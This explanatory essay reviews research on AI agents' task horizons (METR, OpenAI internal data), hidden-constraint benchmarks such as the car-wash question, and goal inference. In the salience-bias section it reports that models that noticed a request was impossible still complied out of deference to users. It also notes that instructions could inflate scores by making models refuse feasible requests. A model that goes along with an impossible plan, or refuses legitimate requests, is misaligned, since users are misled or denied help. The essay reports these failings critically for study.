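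The tasks are also mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually, partly because the models' vision is poor. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. No task in the suite involves a conversation with a person, although most months-long human projects depend on working with others.

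Automatic marking creates another bias, because tasks that a program can mark probably resemble the models' training more closely than ordinary work does. METR has also found that agents' results are substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

METR tried to measure part of the difference between its test tasks and hard real ones by listing 16 "messiness" factors. A task is messier if, for example, a mistake can't be undone, resources are limited, or the surroundings change while the agent works. METR scored every task that takes a person at least a minute and compared the messier half with the tidier half. Agents did worse on the messier half but were improving at a similar rate on both.

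Those results are central to Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer. No model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main finding. The figure deserves more attention than it got, but it describes models from early 2025 and before, and the messier tasks may also be longer.

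Witkin's other objections concern the human times:

- METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful timings per task.
- It paid them by the hour. There were bonuses for speed, but the main one went only to the fastest person on each task, so most people could still earn more by working slowly.
- The published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact.
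- About a third of the task collection from which METR drew most of its tasks has public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

METR did not comment to Transformer before publication. In its January note, it responds to criticism in general, without naming Witkin. METR agrees that top engineers would be faster than its contractors and that nobody should rely on the exact horizon of any one model, but it doesn't mention the hourly pay. Its main defence is that the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in the human times would have little effect on the long-run trend. However, METR acknowledges that it could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

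Witkin replies to this kind of defence that the errors may differ between tasks. If an insider saves a lot of time on long tasks and little on short ones, the true trend is slower. That is plausible, but it can't remove the trend. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew about 200-fold in almost three years. Even if the times for long tasks were 18 times too high and those for short tasks were exactly right, the horizon would still have grown about elevenfold, doubling roughly every ten months. The criticism is a much stronger objection to the claim that a model can do "a 12-hour task".

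### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

Company data avoid the problem of artificial tasks because they cover work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report under the same main title in November. Both describe how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, models that write and run programs with little supervision.

In the November report, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI estimated both the human hours and the success rates.

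Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for broader categories from the same report, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were similarly uneven.

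In the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successes needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The newsletter The Rundown AI notes that the report's charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks failed more often than they succeeded, the published success rates are too high.

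The rise since March may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers give agents as the agents improve. OpenAI itself raises this possibility, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Such a change could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust the agents more may hand over harder work, or they may have learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

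Google published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Naam calculates from the two companies' charts that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. He says benchmarks imply horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

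### Whether the comparison is like for like

Naam's multiples imply an 80 per cent horizon of six to nine hours, which METR has not measured. He estimates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that METR's horizon doubles with every five points. METR's 80 per cent figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. With that figure, the gaps shrink to about 27-fold for Google and 15-fold for OpenAI, although this compares an early 2026 model with the newer ones the companies were using later in the year.

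The two kinds of data also differ in what they count.

| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Chosen for the test, self-contained and fully specified | Work that researchers gave to agents |
| Human time | Mostly timed, with people new to the task; mostly estimated for the longest tasks | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly marked by a program | Estimated from real use |

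The human time estimates could matter most. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the company's code, then an hour in its data may correspond to many hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts this difference and puts it at up to tenfold, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap on his figures. At the top of METR's 5-to-18-fold range, the gap would be about twofold. But that range comes from a few issues in one organisation's software, and nobody has timed newcomers on OpenAI's tasks.

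Comparing the two at 50 per cent success avoids the least certain part of METR's curve. A logistic curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for October. If METR's newest figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, the gap is roughly 18-fold, at the very top of the range that insiders' speed could explain. This estimate is crude because the OpenAI curve is based on only two points.

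The same method puts OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March, so it doubled roughly every five months, a little slower than METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also found slow growth at 80 per cent, from June to October, and treats it as evidence that the gap between benchmarks and reality is widening. The evidence for a widening gap is much weaker at 50 per cent.

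An 80 per cent horizon could stay short while models improve if some kinds of work remain hard at any length. If an agent fails three times in four at one sort of coding, those failures will lower its average success rate even on short tasks, however good it becomes at long tasks of other kinds. This would limit what people can delegate, but it would largely not show up in METR's main measure, the 50 per cent horizon. METR warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, and that it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99 per cent horizon.

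Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an expert's working day. But his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps reflect a projection, and probably a different way of timing human work, as well as the difficulty of real work. A company could separate these effects by timing a few dozen of its finished tasks twice, once with the researcher who knows the project and once with a skilled outsider, and then running the same model on all of them.

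### Work without an answer key

All of these measurements depend on being able to tell whether a task succeeded. Research often lacks a clear test of success, at least at first, and the newest models still do badly on tasks without one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

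METR has also tried an open-ended task with a measurable result, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

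People would have achieved more with the same money, since $10,000 buys about 4 per cent at METR's estimated rate. But that estimate is very uncertain, and it includes the many human ideas that failed. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Gains on this task were also hard to find, because the volunteers had already found dozens of improvements.

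In a related test that Epoch AI ran in autumn 2026, agents tried to recover a training method they had not seen. According to press accounts, the best agent achieved about 35 per cent of the method's gain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another test, in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

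OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and said models had helped carry out those ideas. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

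## Noticing what a request takes for granted

A one-sentence request that calls for no special knowledge can still depend on something it doesn't mention. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Most models failed the question at first. It spread widely, and researchers have since written many more like it. By July 2026, the best models in a multiple-choice test nearly always chose the action that a hidden constraint required, but they also tended to act on constraints that weren't there.

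### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the car wash question to the models for Opper, which gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time and 15 gave mixed answers.

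The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose to drive only four times in ten. Perhaps it favours driving in general. One question isn't enough to distinguish a model that has taken account of the car from one that would also recommend driving to a café. Models can also give odd reasons. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

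For comparison, the survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Wunderlich says that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by his own scores it beats 46, because seven models were right at least eight times in ten. GPT-5 was right seven times, which is too close to the human figure to rank. Each person answered only once, while each model answered ten times, so the survey can't show whether the same person would change their answer between attempts, as 15 of the models did.

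Nearly three in ten people chose to walk, which somewhat supports the objection that the question is ambiguous. People usually ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so a listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, argues in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that a poor answer to a deliberately unclear question is unsurprising. Some of the survey's respondents may also have clicked without thinking.

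Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the models' answers, though. They usually cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment, not the car's location. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash, and then chose walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told the same model that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. It recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

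Many models still got the car-wash question wrong after Danilevsky said it no longer worked as a test because models had learned the answer from the internet. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

### The frame problem

Jo connects the car-wash question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. When an action changes something, almost everything else stays the same, and a reasoning system needs a way to infer this without checking every fact. PDDL solves this part of the problem with its rule that unmentioned facts stay the same.

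The car-wash question is easy when it is written in PDDL. Walking moves only the person, driving moves both the person and the car, and washing requires the car to be at the car wash. A classical planner would immediately choose driving. But whoever wrote that description had already done the difficult part by including the car's location and leaving out the weather, the price of fuel and the colour of the car. Good scores on formal planning tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model would pick out the right facts itself.

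### Distance against the constraint

Li and colleagues began with an experiment on how the distance and the hidden constraint combine. They used seven open models, meaning models whose parameters are public, because these allow a researcher to read off the exact probability of each possible answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. They asked each model the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.
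2. They asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking is sensible there if the shop is near, so these answers show how distance alone affects the model.
3. At each distance *d* they calculated a score, *s*(*d*) = ln *P*(walk) − ln *P*(drive). A positive score favours walking.

If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score should be negative at every distance. If the constraint is only one consideration among others, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

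*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ.

The second pattern appeared in all seven models, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two curves in each. Two similar scenarios, about a petrol station and a tyre shop, gave the same result.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift δ | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
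|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". The constraint lowered its score, but not enough to stop the model from favouring walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, although the constraint shifted its score slightly less than Qwen3-32B's. It got the answer right because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee ten metres away.

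Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but doesn't determine it. They expect a flat curve from a model that treats the constraint as a requirement, which is a stricter standard than getting the answer right. GPT-OSS-120B's curve slopes but never rises above zero. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although their curves sloped too. A slope leads to bad advice only if the misleading cue can become strong enough to outweigh the constraint.

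A more serious limitation is that the models could not write anything before answering. The score measures a model's immediate leaning, which may differ from its answer in normal use. GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards driving on all six wordings of the car-wash question, but in Wunderlich's test it chose to drive only once in ten attempts.

### Which constraints models miss

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts, and gave it to 14 models. Each prompt with a hidden constraint also has a misleading cue, such as a short distance or a low price. The models answered each prompt ten times in free text, and another model marked the answers.

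Average accuracy was 84.2 per cent on the 142 basic prompts in which a constraint applied, but it varied widely with the kind of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window rules the option out | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
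| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition doesn't hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6 per cent of those answers right, and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4 per cent. Part of the gap between presence constraints and the other kinds may come from the cues. The presence prompts use only two of the four kinds of cue, distance and efficiency, and short distances misled the models more than any other cue. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy more. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy was 70 per cent with a strong cue and 84 per cent with a weak one.

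The benchmark also includes rewritten prompts without the constraint. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, and average accuracy was 73.9 per cent. This suggests that some of the correct answers to the original prompts came from a habit of choosing the more laborious option. But the rewrites differed from the originals in length by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording could have caused the drop.

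### Pairs that differ by one edit

CORE-100, the set of 100 paired scenarios that includes the couch and the lamp, avoids this problem because the two versions of each scenario typically differ by only a word or two. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on the set, giving each model seven attempts per version to choose between two labelled options.

There are two ways to fail. A model can miss a constraint that applies, and recommend carrying a couch home on foot. Or it can apply a constraint that is absent, and recommend hiring a van for a lamp. Selectivity, as before, is *S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>, the rate of the demanding choice with the constraint minus the rate without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on the two versions:

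*B* = ½ [*p*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>)] = (1 + *S*) / 2.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the demanding choice every time the constraint applied, so *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1.00. It made the same choice 18 per cent of the time when the constraint was removed, so *p*<sub>R</sub> = 0.18. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. It would have scored 100 per cent on a test that included only the version of each scenario where the constraint applied.

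The amount by which such a test overstates a model's balanced accuracy is half the difference between its two error rates:

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *B* = ½ [*p*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)].

For Claude Opus 4.6 that is ½ (0.18 − 0) = 0.09. All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so the one-sided test overstated how well all of them did. The table shows results for six of the models and the human raters.

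| | Demanding choice, constraint applies (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Demanding choice, constraint absent (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
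| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the one-sided measure but fourth on the paired one. In 81 scenarios it usually chose correctly in both versions, and in the other 19 it usually made the demanding choice in both.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model with a higher selectivity than the human raters, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so this is best read as a tie. The human figure is also optimistic, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, which guaranteed a human selectivity of 0.6 or above regardless of how the raters judged the dropped scenarios. The raters were also trained, worked from written instructions, and had already seen earlier versions of 40 of the scenarios.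 The car wash scenario itself seems to have failed selection, since its label in the 500-prompt set appears on the list of exclusions.

GPT-5.4's score needs some caution too. Li and colleagues left each model's reasoning on its default setting, which for GPT-5.4 is off.

Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is true of only some of them. On the 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100, when the object had to be there, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. On the larger benchmark, where models answered in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 got 81 per cent of the presence questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent. The two labelled options in CORE-100 may make the issue easier to spot.

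These leading models now apply an absent constraint more often than they miss a real one, and they do so with every kind of constraint. This error usually does less harm. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash still gets the card, but someone who walks there to have the car washed has to go back for the car. Balanced accuracy counts the two errors equally, so the model with the higher score doesn't always give better advice. The score is still a good measure of whether a model's answer depends on the constraint at all.

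### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

The largest reported improvement comes from Jo, who builds interview-coaching software. He added instructions and facts to the car-wash question, now with a distance of 100 metres. The most useful addition was STAR, an interview-preparation scheme in which the model sets out the situation, task, action and result before it concludes.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.5 received with the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
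|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car is | 6 |
| The role and STAR | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 |

The step where the model states the task seems to matter most. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Writing the goal down puts the missing condition into the text, where the model can use it for the rest of the answer.

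But the study uses only one question and has no version without the constraint, so an instruction that made the model also recommend driving to buy a gift card would have scored the same.

The benefit also shrank when STAR was part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the original ten-line prompt. When Jo placed STAR inside the 60-line prompt that his coaching software uses, the model got 0 of 20 right with one user's details and 6 of 20 with another's.

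Jo's explanation is that instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", encourage the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In a separate trial, Claude began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps and ended by recommending driving. Opper recorded a similar answer from Claude Opus 4.7, which chose walking and then concluded in its explanation that the user had to drive. A model writes its text in order, so it can't go back and change its answer when later reasoning contradicts it.

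The order of answer and reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned at any point that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and Jo didn't test these changes separately. He also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we don't know how much STAR contributed to its perfect score.

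Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, using their paired scenarios. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal depends on, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 preregistered comparisons showed a reliable improvement after a correction for the number of tests. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041.

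Some prompts worsened performance in ways that a test using only cases where the constraint applied would have missed. A fourth instruction, outside the registered comparisons, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 did almost as well as before when the constraint applied, but its rate of applying absent constraints rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

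The format of the test may have worked against prompting, so these results may be weaker evidence against it than they appear. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the answer. A model that does no reasoning beforehand, as was probably the case for GPT-5.4, has to choose before it can list any conditions. Jo blames this same order for the failures of his long prompt.

The larger benchmark had no such rule, and there the instruction to list conditions did help GPT-5.4. The share of prompts it answered correctly on all ten attempts rose from 72 to 82 per cent when the constraint applied and from 59 to 71 per cent when it didn't. If the instruction had only made the model more cautious, the second figure should have fallen. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the difference between their two tests' results to one cause, because the tests also differ in their scenarios and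 marking.

The format can't explain every disappointing result. DeepSeek R1 reasons before the first line of its answer, yet two of the three registered instructions did not measurably improve its selectivity. On the larger benchmark, the instruction to list conditions lowered Llama 4 Scout's score from 67 to 57 per cent when the constraint applied, but doubled its score when the constraint was absent. A prompt that helps one model may hurt another, and users would have to test it on questions with and without the constraint to find out.

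### Salience bias

One of the options in the car-wash question is right. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that have no right option, because the plan in the request can't work. A user might ask for help carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. To pass, a model must point out that the plan is impossible and must not give a plan or result that assumes it would work.

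Wu and colleagues use the term salience bias for the tendency to focus on prominent but irrelevant details and overlook what the task requires. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 per cent, while GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent and eight models passed fewer than 30 per cent. Pass rates were lower on requests that contained more numbers.

These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each draft request and rewrote those it handled too easily, so they kept requests that had already caused a failure. Many of the requests are also much stranger than the car-wash question.

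Many failures occurred after the model had noticed the problem. Wu and colleagues' results imply that GLM-5.1 complied about 56 per cent of the time after recognising that a request was impossible, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 17 per cent. The paper reports 86 per cent for GLM-5.1, but that figure leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the problem and refused. On these figures, both models recognised the problem at some point in roughly four requests out of five, so the large gap between their pass rates comes mainly from what they did next.

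This kind of failure may come as much from deference to the user as from a lack of common sense. A model that mentions the holes in the spoon and then calculates the number of trips has identified the constraint but followed the request anyway.

Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions on two models, and each instruction raised both models' pass rates. An open-ended instruction to check first whether the task is feasible worked best, and a rigid one that demanded a verdict before anything else worked least well. But every request in the set is impossible, so a model that started refusing sensible requests too would also have improved its score. To rule this out, each request would need to be paired with a feasible version, for example one that replaces the slotted spoon with a solid ladle.

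### Whether the models know the constraint

All of these studies suggest that models often have the knowledge they fail to use. In Jo's trials without any instructions, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, he asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time, though the question nearly gives the answer away.

Wu and colleagues went back to cases in which four models had recognised a problem and complied anyway. They asked about the impossible step again, either pointing out the problem or leaving out the surrounding task, and more than 90 per cent of the new answers passed. They conclude that salience bias suppresses knowledge the models have. But they chose cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it obviously knew about it. Their experiment doesn't show what the models knew in cases where they never mentioned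 the problem.

The extra clauses in CORE-100 are better evidence, because Li and colleagues added them to every scenario, whether or not the model had noticed anything. When a clause stated the prerequisite, such as the couch being too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices rose from 80 to 97 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87 to 98 per cent. An irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. These models can act on a constraint they read, so their usual difficulty is producing it unprompted. But the clause supplies the fact as well as a reminder, so the gain doesn't prove that the model had already learned the fact.

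Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the network. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that the network represents the constraint, but that this information doesn't reach the part of the computation that determines the answer. It proposes two main tests. The first uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the network's internal activity whether the constraint applies. In the second, called patching, researchers copy internal activity from a run where the prompt states the constraint into a run where it doesn't, and check whether the answer improves.

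A successful probe is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions of a question differ only in the words "couch" and "lamp", the probe may only be detecting a word for a heavy object. Patching is more informative because it tests whether the copied activity changes the model's choice. The paper also requires that patching leave the answers to the constraint-free versions unchanged.

The paper concludes that prompting can't fix the failure and that a remedy has to act on the network itself. This conclusion fits most of Li and colleagues' paired comparisons but is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's improvement on both kinds of prompt when the model could list the conditions before answering.

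## Working out what people want and acting on it

Anyone who knows that the user wants a clean car can work out that the car has to go to the car wash. But people often don't state their goal, and an assistant has to infer it from what they say or do, or from the circumstances. One fairly small model inferred goals almost perfectly when it was shown all of a person's actions and reasoned before answering. Models do worse when they have to look for the evidence themselves, and they rarely ask the person.

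### Planning run backwards

A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. An observer who sees the actions can work in the opposite direction and look for the goal that best explains them. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this inverse planning in a 2009 paper in the journal *Cognition*. It is an application of Bayes' rule. If *G* is a possible goal and *a* is what the person did, then

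*P*(*G* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*G*) × *P*(*a* | *G*).

*P*(*G*) is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. *P*(*a* | *G*) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a woman leaves her office in the middle of a long street. A café lies to the north and a library equally far to the south, and she is equally likely to want either. She walks one block north. If she wants coffee, she has wasted nothing. If she wants the library, she has added two blocks to her trip, one north and one back again. Assume that each wasted block makes a route less likely by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72. Her walk north is then *e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.4 times as likely if she wants coffee, and

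*P*(café | one block north) = (0.5 × 7.4) / (0.5 × 7.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.88.

A detour of two blocks has raised the café's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If she goes to the library nine days out of ten, the same walk of one block north raises it to only 45 per cent. After a second block north it is 86 per cent, because a trip to the library would now include four wasted blocks. An observer who relied only on her habits would still predict the library however far north she walked.

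The factor of *e* is an assumption about how carefully people choose their routes. If she wandered at random, no one could infer from her steps where she wanted to go.

### Recognising a goal from actions

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their guesses in this way. They gave each model a PDDL domain, a starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the actions from a plan that achieves one of them. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and name the highest-scoring goal or goals. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples.

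For comparison, they ran a program based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Loading the package, for example, is a landmark for getting it to London. The program picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The table gives the percentage of problems across four domains in which the true goal was among those named.

| Share of the plan's actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
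|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, almost matched the landmark program when given the whole plan. It led when only 10 per cent of the actions were visible, but that lead is less impressive because it named 4.9 goals on average, while the program named 1.3. If a correct answer that names several goals gets only partial credit, the program leads by 39 to 28 with 10 per cent of the actions visible, and GPT-OSS-20B leads by 94 to 89 with all of them visible.

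GPT-4o was right no more often with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, but it cut the number of goals it named from 4.1 to 1.8. A model that ignored the actions would have been right less often as its list got shorter, so GPT-4o evidently used some of the information in them. Gusmão and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that it relies on prior expectations and doesn't take in new evidence. Still, it used far less information than the actions contained. Given the full plan on Blocksworld, the landmark program always listed the true goal, while GPT-4o listed it only 41 per cent of the time.

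The difference between the models may have more to do with how much they wrote before answering than with what they understand. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores first and an explanation afterwards, to stop models from working out the scores within the answer. But GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, which reasons before its answer begins, and it wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem on average. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, and many of those must have been the required list of scores. Its reasoning is off by default, so it probably did little or none before answering. But extra reasoning isn't enough by itself. Qwen3.5-9B wrote more than any other model and often returned an empty or garbled answer.

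The prompt also failed to tell the models that some actions were missing, so a plan might show the robot hand stacking a block it had never picked up. In one such case GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score because the sequence looked impossible, and Qwen3.5-9B sometimes refused to answer. These gaps disappear when the whole plan is visible, so part of GPT-5.4's rise from 55 to 79 per cent could come from seeing a sequence that made sense. Adding a line to the prompt about the missing actions would show how much.

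### Goals missing from an instruction

People who give instructions often state some of their goals and forget others. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models can work out the forgotten goals. They gave the models the goals a person had stated to a robot and the plan the person expected the robot to follow.

Inverse planning applies here too, since a step that serves no stated goal suggests an unstated one. If someone asks for only one package to be delivered to London but expects the truck to load two, she probably wants both delivered. But the truck will also end up in London, and the plan doesn't show whether she wants it there or only needs it for the delivery.

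The researchers generated 500 tasks in five planning domains and removed one to five goals from the robot's list. They also gave the person some false beliefs about the starting state, so that her plan wouldn't work in reality. An answer counted as correct only if it included every hidden goal and no goals she didn't have. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did this in 15 to 56 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain, and Google's Gemma-4-26B in 8 to 32 per cent.

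Both models did better on individual goals than on complete sets. In the Rovers domain, Qwen3.5-27B found 75 per cent of the hidden goals but got the complete set right in 56 per cent of tasks. Both models are mid-sized and open, and Sikes and Sreedharan leave tests of paid models to future work, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

### Predicting people and persuading them

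A woman walking north might want coffee, or she might want a book and believe that the library is closed. The difference hardly matters for predicting where she will go, but it matters a great deal for getting her to turn round, because telling her that the library is open works only if she wants the book.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models cover only prediction. Their task, MindGames, requires a player to infer what another party believes and wants, then persuade them to act differently. People did significantly better than OpenAI's o1 on this task, but o1 did better in a version that required very little inference about the other party's mind.

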